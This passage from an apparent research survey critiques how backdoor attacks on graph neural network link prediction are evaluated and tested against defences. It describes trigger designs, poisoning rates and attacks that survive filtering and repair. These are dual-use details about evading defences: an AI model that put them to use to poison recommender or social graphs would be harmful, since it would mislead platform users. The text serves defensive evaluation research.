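Something like attack C has happened in node classification. In a study of graphs with several types of node, Chen and colleagues ran an older attack, DPGBA, against a model called RGCN on ACM, a network of academic papers. The ASR was 100%, but the model classified only 52% of clean papers correctly, compared with an average of 90% for models trained on clean data.

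In link prediction, the BPD can be zero despite this failure, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If poisoning added 1.5 to every inner product, the order would stay the same. But an unlinked pair whose inner product was −1 would now have 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62 and counts as a predicted link. A graph autoencoder can produce such a shift by giving every embedding the same extra component.

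The two conditions in the usual definition of a backdoor omit one of the four combinations of model and input, $f_c(\tilde{e})$, which is the clean model's prediction when the trigger is present. If the clean model already predicts a link whenever the trigger is present, an attacker could meet both conditions without changing the model. Adding a third condition, $f_c(\tilde{e})=f_c(e)$, would rule this out.

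Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report how a clean model responds to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues must have had clean models, since their ASR counts only targets that the clean model classified correctly. Testing those models on the trigger would have taken one more prediction per target. In the Dyn-Backdoor paper, Chen, Xiong and colleagues plot a cleanly trained model beside the attacks, but they compare only its AUC in their discussion. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* includes a test of a clean model on the trigger, and its results resemble attack A's.

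The test has to compare the clean and backdoored models on the same graph. In the transductive setting, poisoning changes the model's weights and also leaves trigger links and false links in the graph, which alter the embeddings that any model computes from it, even a clean one. If researchers gave the clean model the original graph and the backdoored model the poisoned one, they could mistake the effect of these links for a rule stored in the weights.

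Researchers also need more than one clean model, because choosing targets by a single clean model's predictions can create false successes. Suppose a clean model correctly scores 900 of 1,000 unlinked pairs below the cut-off, and the researchers keep only those 900 as targets. A second clean model, trained from a different random start, will probably score some of them above the cut-off. An ASR calculated on the 900 pairs would count these as successes even though nobody had attacked either model.

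### What random triggers suggest

Zheng and colleagues' random triggers give some indication of how much the trigger's design matters. Each has as many links as the optimised trigger and two new nodes, whose features are taken at random from existing nodes. The table gives the ASR on Cora, in per cent.

| Model | Random trigger | Link-Backdoor | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 77.4 | 81.3 | 3.9 |
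| VGAE | 74.1 | 83.2 | 9.1 |
| ARVGA | 68.8 | 85.3 | 16.5 |
| ARGA | 66.1 | 92.6 | 26.5 |
| GIC | 34.5 | 99.4 | 64.9 |

On GAE, optimisation added less than four points, so almost any pair of new nodes with enough links would have worked nearly as well. This is consistent with the calculation in which an untrained model raised a pair's score because the two nodes shared a neighbour. A random trigger usually gives the two targets a shared neighbour. If the trigger has four or five of the five possible links, at least one new node must link to both targets. With three links, this happens in six of the ten possible arrangements.

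On GIC, the random trigger mostly failed and the optimised one almost always worked, so the pattern itself clearly mattered.

The random triggers were also in the training data with false labels, so this comparison does not show what poisoning contributed. The 77.4% on GAE could come from a backdoor that responds to any extra neighbours or from ordinary link prediction. The large gap on GIC doesn't prove that the model learned a backdoor either, because Zheng and colleagues first optimise the trigger against a clean model, and it might have worked on a clean GIC as well.

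### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

The papers use the same names for different quantities. The next table compares their definitions.

| | Link-Backdoor | Single-node attack | Dyn-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets counted in the ASR | Those the clean model classified correctly | All attacked unlinked pairs | 50 links per goal, at times when the clean model was correct |
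| Poisoning rate used for the main results | 10% | 1% in the comparison with Link-Backdoor | 5% |
| What the poisoning rate is a share of | Not stated | Number of nodes | Not stated |

The definitions in the first row can give different results for the same attack. Suppose a clean model wrongly predicts links for 20 of 100 unlinked pairs. The trigger then makes the model predict links for 60 of the other 80, and the model still predicts links for the first 20. The ASR is 60/80, or 75%, by Zheng and colleagues' definition and 80/100, or 80%, by Sun and colleagues' definition. An attack that did nothing would have an ASR of 0% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

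The targets also differ in difficulty. Chen, Xiong and colleagues tried to make the model predict nonexistent links only between pairs that the clean model scored below 0.1. For such a pair to score above 0.5, its log-odds (the number the sigmoid turns into a score) must rise by at least 2.2. Link-Backdoor's definition allows a target with a clean score of 0.49, which needs a rise of only 0.04.

Poisoning rates are also hard to compare because the attacks define them differently. On Cora, a rate of 1% means 27 pairs in the single-node attack but 46 in the homophily-guided attack, whose rate is a percentage of training links.

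Sun and colleagues compare their own results with copied figures for Link-Backdoor, but the experiments used different poisoning rates and definitions of success. The comparison also leaves out GIC, the model on which Link-Backdoor reached 99.4% on Cora and 99.9% on Citeseer. Sun and colleagues list Link-Backdoor's ASR for GAE on Citeseer as 82.25%, while Zheng and colleagues give 82.85%.

Nine of the 16 ASR and BPD values that Sun and colleagues report for CS at poisoning rates of 2% and 5% are identical to those for Citeseer. The ASR for GAE on Cora at the standard settings is also inconsistent, at 99.00% in one table and 99.98% in another, while the other three models have almost the same values in both. Until someone explains or repeats these results, the CS figures at 2% and 5% should not count as evidence about how the attack scales with the poisoning rate.

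Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues state how many pairs they attacked at test time, so readers can't calculate the sampling error. With 50 independent targets and an ASR of 90%, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about eight percentage points. Although the papers report success rates to two decimal places, a difference of two or three points would then be weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

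### Targets that share one graph

The usual margin of error assumes that the targets are independent, but in a graph a trigger attached to one target can affect another. Chen and colleagues argue that this interference distorts the attack success rate (ASR). Many researchers measure the ASR by attaching triggers to all the test nodes at once and counting how many the model misclassifies, so each node's prediction depends on nearby triggers as well as its own.

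Chen and colleagues tested how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the share of test nodes that carry a trigger at the same time. At 1%, they attached triggers to one hundredth of the test nodes, measured the ASR, removed the triggers and moved on to the next hundredth until they had covered the whole test set. They repeated this with larger shares up to 100%, and also with a single node at a time. As the share grew, the ASR rose steadily for some combinations of attack and model and fell steadily for others. They suggest that nearby triggers can either reinforce each other or give the model conflicting signals. To avoid this, they attach one trigger at a time and average the results.

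The experiments cover only node labels in graphs with several types of node, where the problem may be unusually severe. ACM has 3,025 papers but 56 subjects. If a model treats papers on the same subject as neighbours, each paper has at least 53 neighbours on average, and any of them might carry a trigger.

Link prediction has the same problem in principle, and attacks that reuse a trigger node are especially prone to it. In the untrained one-layer model from the shared-neighbour calculation, a trigger node that already has 54 links from poisoning adds 0.12 to a new pair's inner product if the attacker activates only that pair. If a researcher activates 500 test pairs at once, the node has 1,054 links and adds only 0.007 to each pair's inner product, about 18 times less. The measured ASR could then be much lower than an attacker would achieve against a single pair.

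The error can also go the other way. In a two-layer model, each target pair receives the features of all the other targets through the trigger node they are all attached to, which gives the pair's two endpoints more in common. Attacks that use a separate bridge for every pair avoid both effects unless the pairs share endpoints or lie close together. None of the papers on static link backdoors measures how the ASR changes with the number of active triggers, so the size of the error is unknown.

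Testing one target at a time is right when the attacker wants a single link, but an attacker who wants to control 500 links at once needs to know how well 500 simultaneous triggers work. Researchers could report results for both cases and treat the number of active triggers as part of the attack.

The ASR also depends on how much the graph changes between when the attacker builds a trigger and when the model uses it. Chen and colleagues added noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbours after the attacker had built the triggers. Triggers fitted to their surroundings, except DPGBA's, became much less successful, while fixed triggers usually lost only a little. The homophily-guided attack, which fits each bridge to its surroundings, might therefore lose more than the single-node attack if users update their profiles before the model runs.

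### What a small drop in AUC leaves out

Papers on link backdoors treat a small BPD as evidence of stealth. A small BPD shows that the model is still accurate on clean data, which matters if the owner checks nothing else. But BPD doesn't measure how noticeable the trigger is. A trigger node could have more links than any other node in the graph and still leave the AUC unchanged.

The BPD is less precise than it seems, even as a measure of accuracy. For GAE on Cora, Sun and colleagues report a BPD of −1.30, which would mean that the attack improved the model. When they varied the size of the trigger from 0.2% to 5% of the features, the BPD stayed between −1.27 and −1.38, so the trigger's features can't explain much of it. Readers would need the AUC of several separately trained clean models to tell whether a one-point difference comes from the attack or from normal variation between training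 runs. Sun and colleagues report neither this variation nor the AUC values they used to calculate the BPD.

The BPD also doesn't capture any disruption caused by using the backdoor, because researchers measure it without the trigger. Linking a trigger node to a target paper in Cora changes that paper's embedding and therefore its score with about 2,700 other papers. If the target node represented a user instead, and many of these scores passed the cut-off, that user might suddenly see dozens of strange recommendations. Researchers could measure this disruption by counting the predictions that change besides the one the attacker wanted, but none of the papers on static link backdoors does so.

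Zheng and colleagues drew graphs with and without triggers and found that they looked similar. They also point to the small share of injected nodes. Neither argument is strong evidence about detection. Two extra nodes are hard to see in a picture of thousands, whatever they look like, but an owner would search with a program. The share of injected nodes also doesn't reflect how many links each one has. The single-node trigger on Cora can have 54 links while making up only 0.04% of the graph.

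A direct test of stealth would compare each injected node with the existing ones. Researchers could report what share of real nodes have more links, what share have more features, and what share are less similar to their neighbours. They should also test these properties together, because a bridge node with two links and a long list of words may be ordinary in each respect but unusual in combination.

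The most practical measure is how many nodes an investigator would have to check before finding the trigger. Suppose 20 papers in Cora have more links than the trigger node. An investigator who starts with the best-connected papers would find it on the 21st check, and the trigger would rank above 99.3% of real nodes by degree. On Physics, the same percentage would mean about 255 checks. The count is more useful than the percentage because it shows how much work the search takes on a given graph.

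### From sampled pairs to ranked lists

The AUC compares real links with randomly chosen unlinked pairs, most of which are easy to reject. A recommender has a harder task because it must choose a few candidates from the whole network. Kipf and Welling's graph autoencoder had an AUC of about 91% on Cora, a citation network of some 2,700 papers. A hidden link therefore scored lower, on average, than about 9% of unlinked pairs. For a single paper, 9% of the possible partners is about 240, so a list of ten recommendations would often leave out the real link.

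A small BPD looks less harmless by the same arithmetic. A drop of one percentage point on Cora means that 36,600 more unlinked pairs score above an average real link. When the possible links for a single paper are ranked, the real one falls by about 27 places.

An attack can also ruin the top of every recommendation list with little effect on the AUC. Suppose poisoning ranks ten false partners above the real ones for every paper in Cora and changes no other scores. These ten are 0.37% of each paper's possible partners, so the AUC falls by less than 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues treat changes of under one point as a sign that an attack is stealthy, even though all of the top ten recommendations in this example would be wrong.

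Ranking matters for the success rate as well. Suppose a trigger raises a pair's score until it beats 95% of a paper's other candidates. At a cut-off of 0.5 this may count as a success, but about 135 candidates still rank higher, and a list of ten would never show the link. A more realistic measure for $M$ attacked pairs is the share in which $v$ appears among the first $k$ recommendations for $u$:

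$$\text{Hit@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}_u(v)\le k\big].$$

Researchers must rank $v$ against every candidate that the system would consider, because a small sample makes the result look better. A pair that scores higher than 99% of the alternatives ranks about second among 100 random candidates, 28th among Cora's papers and 10,000th in a network with a million users. Of the link backdoors discussed so far, only SNT-BA, the attack on recommender systems, has published results for ranked lists.

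This dependence on size also limits what the benchmarks can show about deployed systems. The static attacks were tested on networks of 2,708 to 34,493 papers or authors, and Dyn-Backdoor was tested on networks of 167 to 2,029 people. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs. Even if its model wrongly accepted one unlinked pair in a thousand, it would predict about 500 million false links, so the platform would have to rank candidates instead of acting on every score above 0.5.

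Large platforms may remove suspicious accounts and shortlist candidate links before a graph model scores them. A shortlist could block the attack by leaving out the target pair. It could also help the attacker, because a platform that shortlists friends of friends would add the target pair once the two users share a fake friend. None of the papers on static or snapshot link backdoors tests a deployed system, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

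### A minimum set of measurements

Researchers could make most of these measurements on models that they already train for their experiments. A convincing study of a link backdoor would report at least the following:

- The share of target pairs predicted as linked in all four cases (clean or backdoored model, with or without the trigger), on the same graph and over several training runs of each model. A separate clean model should select the targets.
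- The scores of the target pairs before and after the trigger, next to the scores of real links, and the ASR at a cut-off that accepts a stated share of unlinked pairs.
- The rank of each target among all candidates, with Hit@$k$ for a list length that a real system might use.
- The ASR with one active trigger and with as many as the attacker plans to use, together with the number of targets and a margin of error that allows for their dependence.
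- The attack's cost in plain counts of new nodes, new links and false links before training, and of new nodes and links for each later target.
- The position of every injected node among the real ones by degree, number of features and similarity to its neighbours, and the number of nodes an investigator would have to check to find it.
- The AUC and a ranking measure on clean data, with their variation between training runs, and the number of unrelated predictions that change when the attacker attaches the trigger.
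- Results for earlier attacks that the researchers have run again with the same targets, budget and definition of success.

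## Defences and what they have been tested on

A defender can filter the training graph, train the model to resist triggers, repair the model after training, or check new nodes before the model uses them. Researchers developed most of these defences for node classification, and few published tests involve backdoors in link prediction models.

| Defence | What the defender does | Task in the published tests | Triggers in the tests? |
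|---|---|---|---|
| Feature noise | Randomises some features of the injected nodes | Links in static graphs | Yes |
| Prune | Deletes links between dissimilar nodes | Node labels | Yes |
| OD (outlier detection) | Removes nodes that do not fit the rest of the data | Node labels | Yes |
| SimGuard | Removes nodes that are too similar to each other | Node labels | Yes |
| RIGBD | Finds nodes whose predictions depend on a few links, then retrains | Node labels | Yes |
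| GraphNAD | Repairs a trained model with a little clean data | Labels of whole graphs | Yes |
| T-Shield | Ignores unlikely interactions during training | Links in event streams | No |

Filtering and repair can achieve less in link prediction than these tests suggest. Both try to recover the model that clean training would have produced, but that model already tends to predict a link when two nodes gain a shared neighbour. Poisoning raised the homophily-guided attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points, so even a perfect filter or repair would have lowered it by only that much. The defender has to deal with the trigger node at test time to stop the remaining attacks.

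### The tests in the attack papers

Zheng and colleagues tested one defence against Link-Backdoor. They randomly changed 10% of the injected nodes' features at test time. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by 5.5 points on Cora, 7.8 on Citeseer and 3.8 on Pubmed. They reported an average fall of 8.26 points and concluded that the attack is hard to defend against. Their text describes a test on VGAE alone, but the figure's caption mentions five models. If the average covers VGAE on all five networks, the ASR fell by an average of about 12 points on the other two, Cora_ML and CS.

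This is a weak test because it assumes that the defender knows which nodes the attacker injected. A defender who knew that could remove the trigger by deleting those nodes. Changing only the features leaves the trigger's links in place, so the two targets keep any neighbour they share through the trigger.

Random changes may not even weaken the features. Suppose an injected node has $k$ of $D$ binary features and the defender flips a random tenth of all $D$ values. The node then has, on average,

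$$0.9k + 0.1(D-k)$$

features, which is more than $k$ whenever the node started with fewer than half of them. On Cora, a node with 14 words would end up with about 154. In the untrained one-layer model, a shared neighbour with more features raises the pair's score, so this defence would help the attacker. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether they flipped values or changed them in some other way.

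Chen, Xiong and colleagues claim that Dyn-Backdoor still succeeds more than 90% of the time under a possible defence. The main text of their preprint does not describe the defence or report the test results, so readers cannot judge how demanding the test was. The figure also cannot apply to every setting, because the attack's average success rate for hiding links on the Radoslaw network was below 90% even without a defence.

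### Filtering the training graph

Prune, from Dai and colleagues, deletes the links between the least similar nodes. OD, from the paper that introduced DPGBA, trains an autoencoder to reproduce the nodes and removes those with large errors. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* adds a third filter, SimGuard, which exploits the similarity between trigger nodes. GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are meant to fit each trigger to its target, but their trigger nodes resemble each other far more than ordinary nodes do. On Cora, almost all the trigger nodes from GTA and DPGBA have the same number of links and nearly the same features.

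SimGuard first groups nodes with similar features, using a clustering method called DBSCAN. Some real nodes are also very similar, so it flags a group only if its members have almost exactly the same number of links. UGBA's triggers are more varied, and for these SimGuard computes a second score. It compares a node's features $x$ with those of $m$ selected clean nodes $y_1,\dots,y_m$:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert_1}{\lVert x\rVert_1+\lVert y_i\rVert_1}.$$

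SimGuard ranks all nodes by this score, finds the largest gap between consecutive scores, and flags the nodes above that gap. It then uses the flagged nodes and a set of reliably clean ones to train a detector, which can remove triggers from new graphs at test time.

The paper also introduces a recovery rate, which measures how often attacked nodes return to the prediction they had before the attack. The next table gives the paper's results on OGB-arxiv. Each cell shows the ASR followed by the recovery rate, both in per cent.

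| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 / not given | 97.5 / not given | 92.6 / not given |
| Prune | 0.0 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 3.6 | 10.7 / 85.7 |
| OD | 0.4 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 6.7 | 92.0 / 7.3 |
| RIGBD | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 4.0 / 7.3 |
| SimGuard | 0.0 / 97.2 | 0.0 / 99.0 | 0.0 / 95.1 |

Prune and OD each fail against an attack optimised for the property they check. UGBA defeats Prune by training its triggers to resemble their neighbours, and DPGBA defeats OD by training its triggers to look like typical nodes. SimGuard does well against all three attacks, but none of them tries to make its triggers differ from each other. The paper reports that adaptive attackers, who design an attack with the defence in mind, could not easily remove the similarity between triggers.

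A low ASR can also come from a model that classifies poorly. Under GTA, the model trained with RIGBD classified only 2.4% of clean papers correctly. ASR can also stay high even when a defence works. With SimGuard, DPGBA's ASR on the Flickr network was still 86%, although 99.8% of the attacked nodes had recovered. Most likely, the model already assigned most of these nodes to the target class before the attack.

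### What the filters would find in a link backdoor

Pruning does more harm in link prediction because the deleted links are also training examples. After Sun and colleagues' attack with 27 poisoned pairs, Cora has about 5,510 links, of which at most 81 come from the attacker. Deleting the least similar 10% would remove about 551 links, including at least 470 real citations. The model would also learn from a graph in which dissimilar papers rarely cite each other. A defender could reduce the harm by leaving doubtful links out of message passing but keeping them as labels, although the false links would then remain as labels too.

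False alarms are a problem even in node classification. On Cora, Prune found every GTA trigger, but only 0.86% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. SimGuard found all the triggers on Cora without a false alarm.

SimGuard's first step needs several similar trigger nodes, but published backdoor attacks on link prediction often do not provide them. Sun and colleagues inject only one node. Zheng and colleagues appear to reuse two, which is fewer than most of the minimum cluster sizes tested in the SimGuard paper (2 to 15). The homophily-guided attack injects many bridge nodes, all with exactly two links, but gives each one different features.

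The second score may not help much on sparse data. Two papers with 20 words each that share one word have a distance of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Sun and colleagues' trigger, which contains only rare words, would score close to 1, but so would many ordinary papers. OD might do better, because an autoencoder has few examples from which to learn the rarest words.

A defender can also examine the links. If the 27 poisoned pairs have no papers in common, the trigger node has 54 neighbours, each with a false link to one other neighbour. The neighbours of a real, well-connected paper are unlikely to divide so neatly into pairs. In the homophily-guided attack, the links form many separate triangles instead, each containing a bridge with no other links. Small triangles are common in real networks, so the defender would have to look for an unusual number of them, or for bridges with too many words.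 If the records have dates, the defender can also check whether a node gained all its links at once.

### Training against the trigger

RIGBD randomly deletes links to find nodes with unstable predictions, then retrains the model to move those predictions away from the suspected target class. Unlike filtering, this could make the model respond less to a trigger than a clean model would, because it trains the model directly against the trigger pattern.

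Random deletion should also disrupt link triggers more often than triggers attached to a single node. If the defender deletes half the links, a trigger attached to one node by one link survives half the time, while a shared neighbour survives only a quarter of the time because it needs both its links. If two injected nodes each link to both targets, at least one of them keeps both links about 44% of the time. But a pair with only one real shared neighbour would be just as unstable as a pair with one injected neighbour, so a defender would need other evidence before calling an unstable pair poisoned.

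The SimGuard paper's main criticism of RIGBD is that a node moved away from the target class may still get the wrong label. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes, the trigger dominates each attacked node's features, and retraining pushes these nodes equally towards every other class. The expected recovery rate is then

$$\frac{1-\rho}{K-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of attacked nodes that the model assigned to the target class before the attack. Cora has seven classes, so the formula gives at most 16.7%. When the researchers told RIGBD exactly which nodes had triggers, the measured rate was 15.9% for both GTA and UGBA.

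This objection mostly doesn't apply to link prediction, because there are only two possible answers. With $K=2$, the formula gives $1-\rho$, so every pair recovers except those that the model would have linked anyway. RIGBD may therefore suit links better than node labels. The main risk is that a trigger can look like an ordinary shared neighbour, so retraining the model to rely less on the homophily-guided bridges could also make it miss real links that depend on shared neighbours.

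RIGBD's reliability is also unclear. Against UGBA on Pubmed, the SimGuard paper reports an ASR of 97% with RIGBD, while Liu and Li found an average of 39% over several training methods. Against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, the SimGuard paper reports 4%, while Liu and Li found 60%. The experiments had different settings. The SimGuard paper's RIGBD results for DPGBA are also identical on Cora and Pubmed to two decimal places, so at least one set may be a copying error.

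Some models are designed to limit a neighbour's influence. GNNGuard, which gives less weight to dissimilar neighbours during message passing, cut GTA's ASR on Cora from 100% to 12% but did not lower UGBA's. With RobustGCN, another such model, both attacks kept an ASR above 80%.

### An attack that survives three defences

Liu and Li's own attack, CP-GBA, starts from real subgraphs around nodes of the target class. It clusters these subgraphs, keeps a few representative ones, and optimises them as triggers. To poison a node, the attacker attaches the trigger that most resembles it. On four networks, CP-GBA's ASR was 92% to 96% without a defence and 88% to 97% under Prune, OD and RIGBD. In the same experiments, UGBA's ASR under RIGBD was 21% to 47%.

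Much of this resistance may come from starting with real subgraphs. When Liu and Li optimised the triggers against an ordinary supervised GCN instead of a prompt-based model, the ASR was lower, but RIGBD reduced it by at most about three points. CP-GBA is only partly adaptive, because its loss penalises links between dissimilar nodes, which Prune checks for, but has no term aimed at OD or RIGBD.

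The experiments do not include SimGuard, which might do better. Liu and Li found that 20 triggers were enough, and if the attacker attaches the same few triggers to many nodes, the graph will contain identical copies that SimGuard's clustering should find easily. CP-GBA attacks only node labels, so its results do not show whether a link trigger copied from real nodes would survive the same defences.

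### Filtering an event stream

Lee and colleagues developed T-Shield alongside their T-Spear attack. While a temporal model trains, T-Shield scores each interaction with the model's link classifier and ignores those that score below a threshold. The classifier's scores are unreliable early in training, so the threshold starts low and rises as training continues. A second term in the loss discourages sudden changes in a node's embedding between consecutive interactions, particularly when the interactions are close together in time.

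The next table gives results for TGN with a 30% T-Spear budget. The middle columns give the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), multiplied by 100. The last column shows how well T-Shield separated false interactions from real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Data | TGN, clean data | TGN, poisoned data | T-Shield, poisoned data | AUC for detecting false interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 76.1 | 0.86 |
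| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 53.9 | 0.67 |
| UCI | 44.2 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 0.62 |

T-Shield recovered nearly four fifths of the lost performance on Wikipedia but less than half on MOOC. On UCI, it did better on poisoned data than plain TGN did on clean data, so some of its gain there is probably unrelated to the attack. Nearly all the benefit came from the filter, which alone improved MRR by 11.0%, averaged over three datasets and three budgets, compared with 11.2% for the full method.

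Lee and colleagues tested T-Shield against random interactions and T-Spear, but not against backdoor triggers. T-Spear is a favourable case for T-Shield's filter because it adds interactions that a TGN scores as unlikely. With a backdoor, the model may learn to predict a false link after the trigger. This would raise the link's score, which may exceed the filter's threshold by the time that threshold is high enough to matter. The filter could still catch the trigger's own contacts, but it might also discard the first interactions of real new users. The smoothness term might weaken a trigger made of several quick contacts, though it added little in the published tests.

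### Repairing a trained model

Someone who buys a trained model may not have its training graph to filter, but can still try to repair the model. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training on a small clean dataset. In distillation, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model as a teacher, then trains the backdoored original to imitate it. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, tested both on PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, after a GTA attack with an average ASR of 93.9%. The table below gives the ASR after repair, in per cent, for three kinds of GNN.

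| Clean data available | Method | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fine-tuning | 84.4 | 86.0 | 42.5 |
| 5% | Distillation | 72.5 | 79.5 | 41.1 |
| 20% | Fine-tuning | 63.4 | 38.9 | 22.9 |
| 20% | Distillation | 59.2 | 23.5 | 21.0 |

Even with 20% of clean data, more than half of the attacks still worked on the GCN, the type of encoder used in most link prediction attacks. The paper's summary, that 15% to 20% of clean data brings the attack success rate below 25%, is therefore too optimistic for this encoder.

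GraphNAD also uses a teacher, but makes the backdoored model match it inside the network as well. For each layer, it trains the backdoored model to reproduce the teacher's attention representation, a summary of which information matters most in that layer. It also matches the relations between layers. With 3% of clean data, GraphNAD reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% and lowered accuracy by no more than 5%. When the defender had only public data from a different distribution, the ASR still fell below 10%.

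These results concern labels for whole graphs. A graph autoencoder has the same kind of GCN layers, so a defender could try the method on links, but clean data are harder to define. On Cora, 3% of the links amounts to about 160 citations, which a person could check by hand. But if a fake paper is attached to one of the cited papers, message passing still carries its features into the example, so the defender would also have to check the neighbourhood of each link.

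### Checks at test time

An attacker can still add a shared neighbour later, even if the training graph is clean or the model has been repaired. Prune and SimGuard's detector can run on new graphs at test time, so they could in principle remove the trigger node's links before the model scores a pair. Their published results do not show how often they would remove the links of real new users in a link prediction system.

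A more targeted check would score each newly predicted link twice, with and without the most recent node that connects to both ends. In the untrained one-layer example, removing the only shared neighbour lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.5. If the pair had five equally connected shared neighbours, removing one would lower the inner product by only about a fifth. The check picks out predictions that depend on a single new node. It can't distinguish a fake account from a real mutual friend, so the operator would still have to examine the node's features, age and other links.

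The operator could also leave new accounts out of other users' embeddings for a few weeks. This would block a newly opened account whether or not anyone had poisoned the model, and the defender would not need to recognise the trigger. However, real new users would also have no influence on recommendations during that time. Attackers could respond by opening accounts early and keeping them active until the delay ends. This could take considerable work for the homophily-guided attack, which uses a separate account for every target pair, but an attacker with a single reusable node would have to wait only once.
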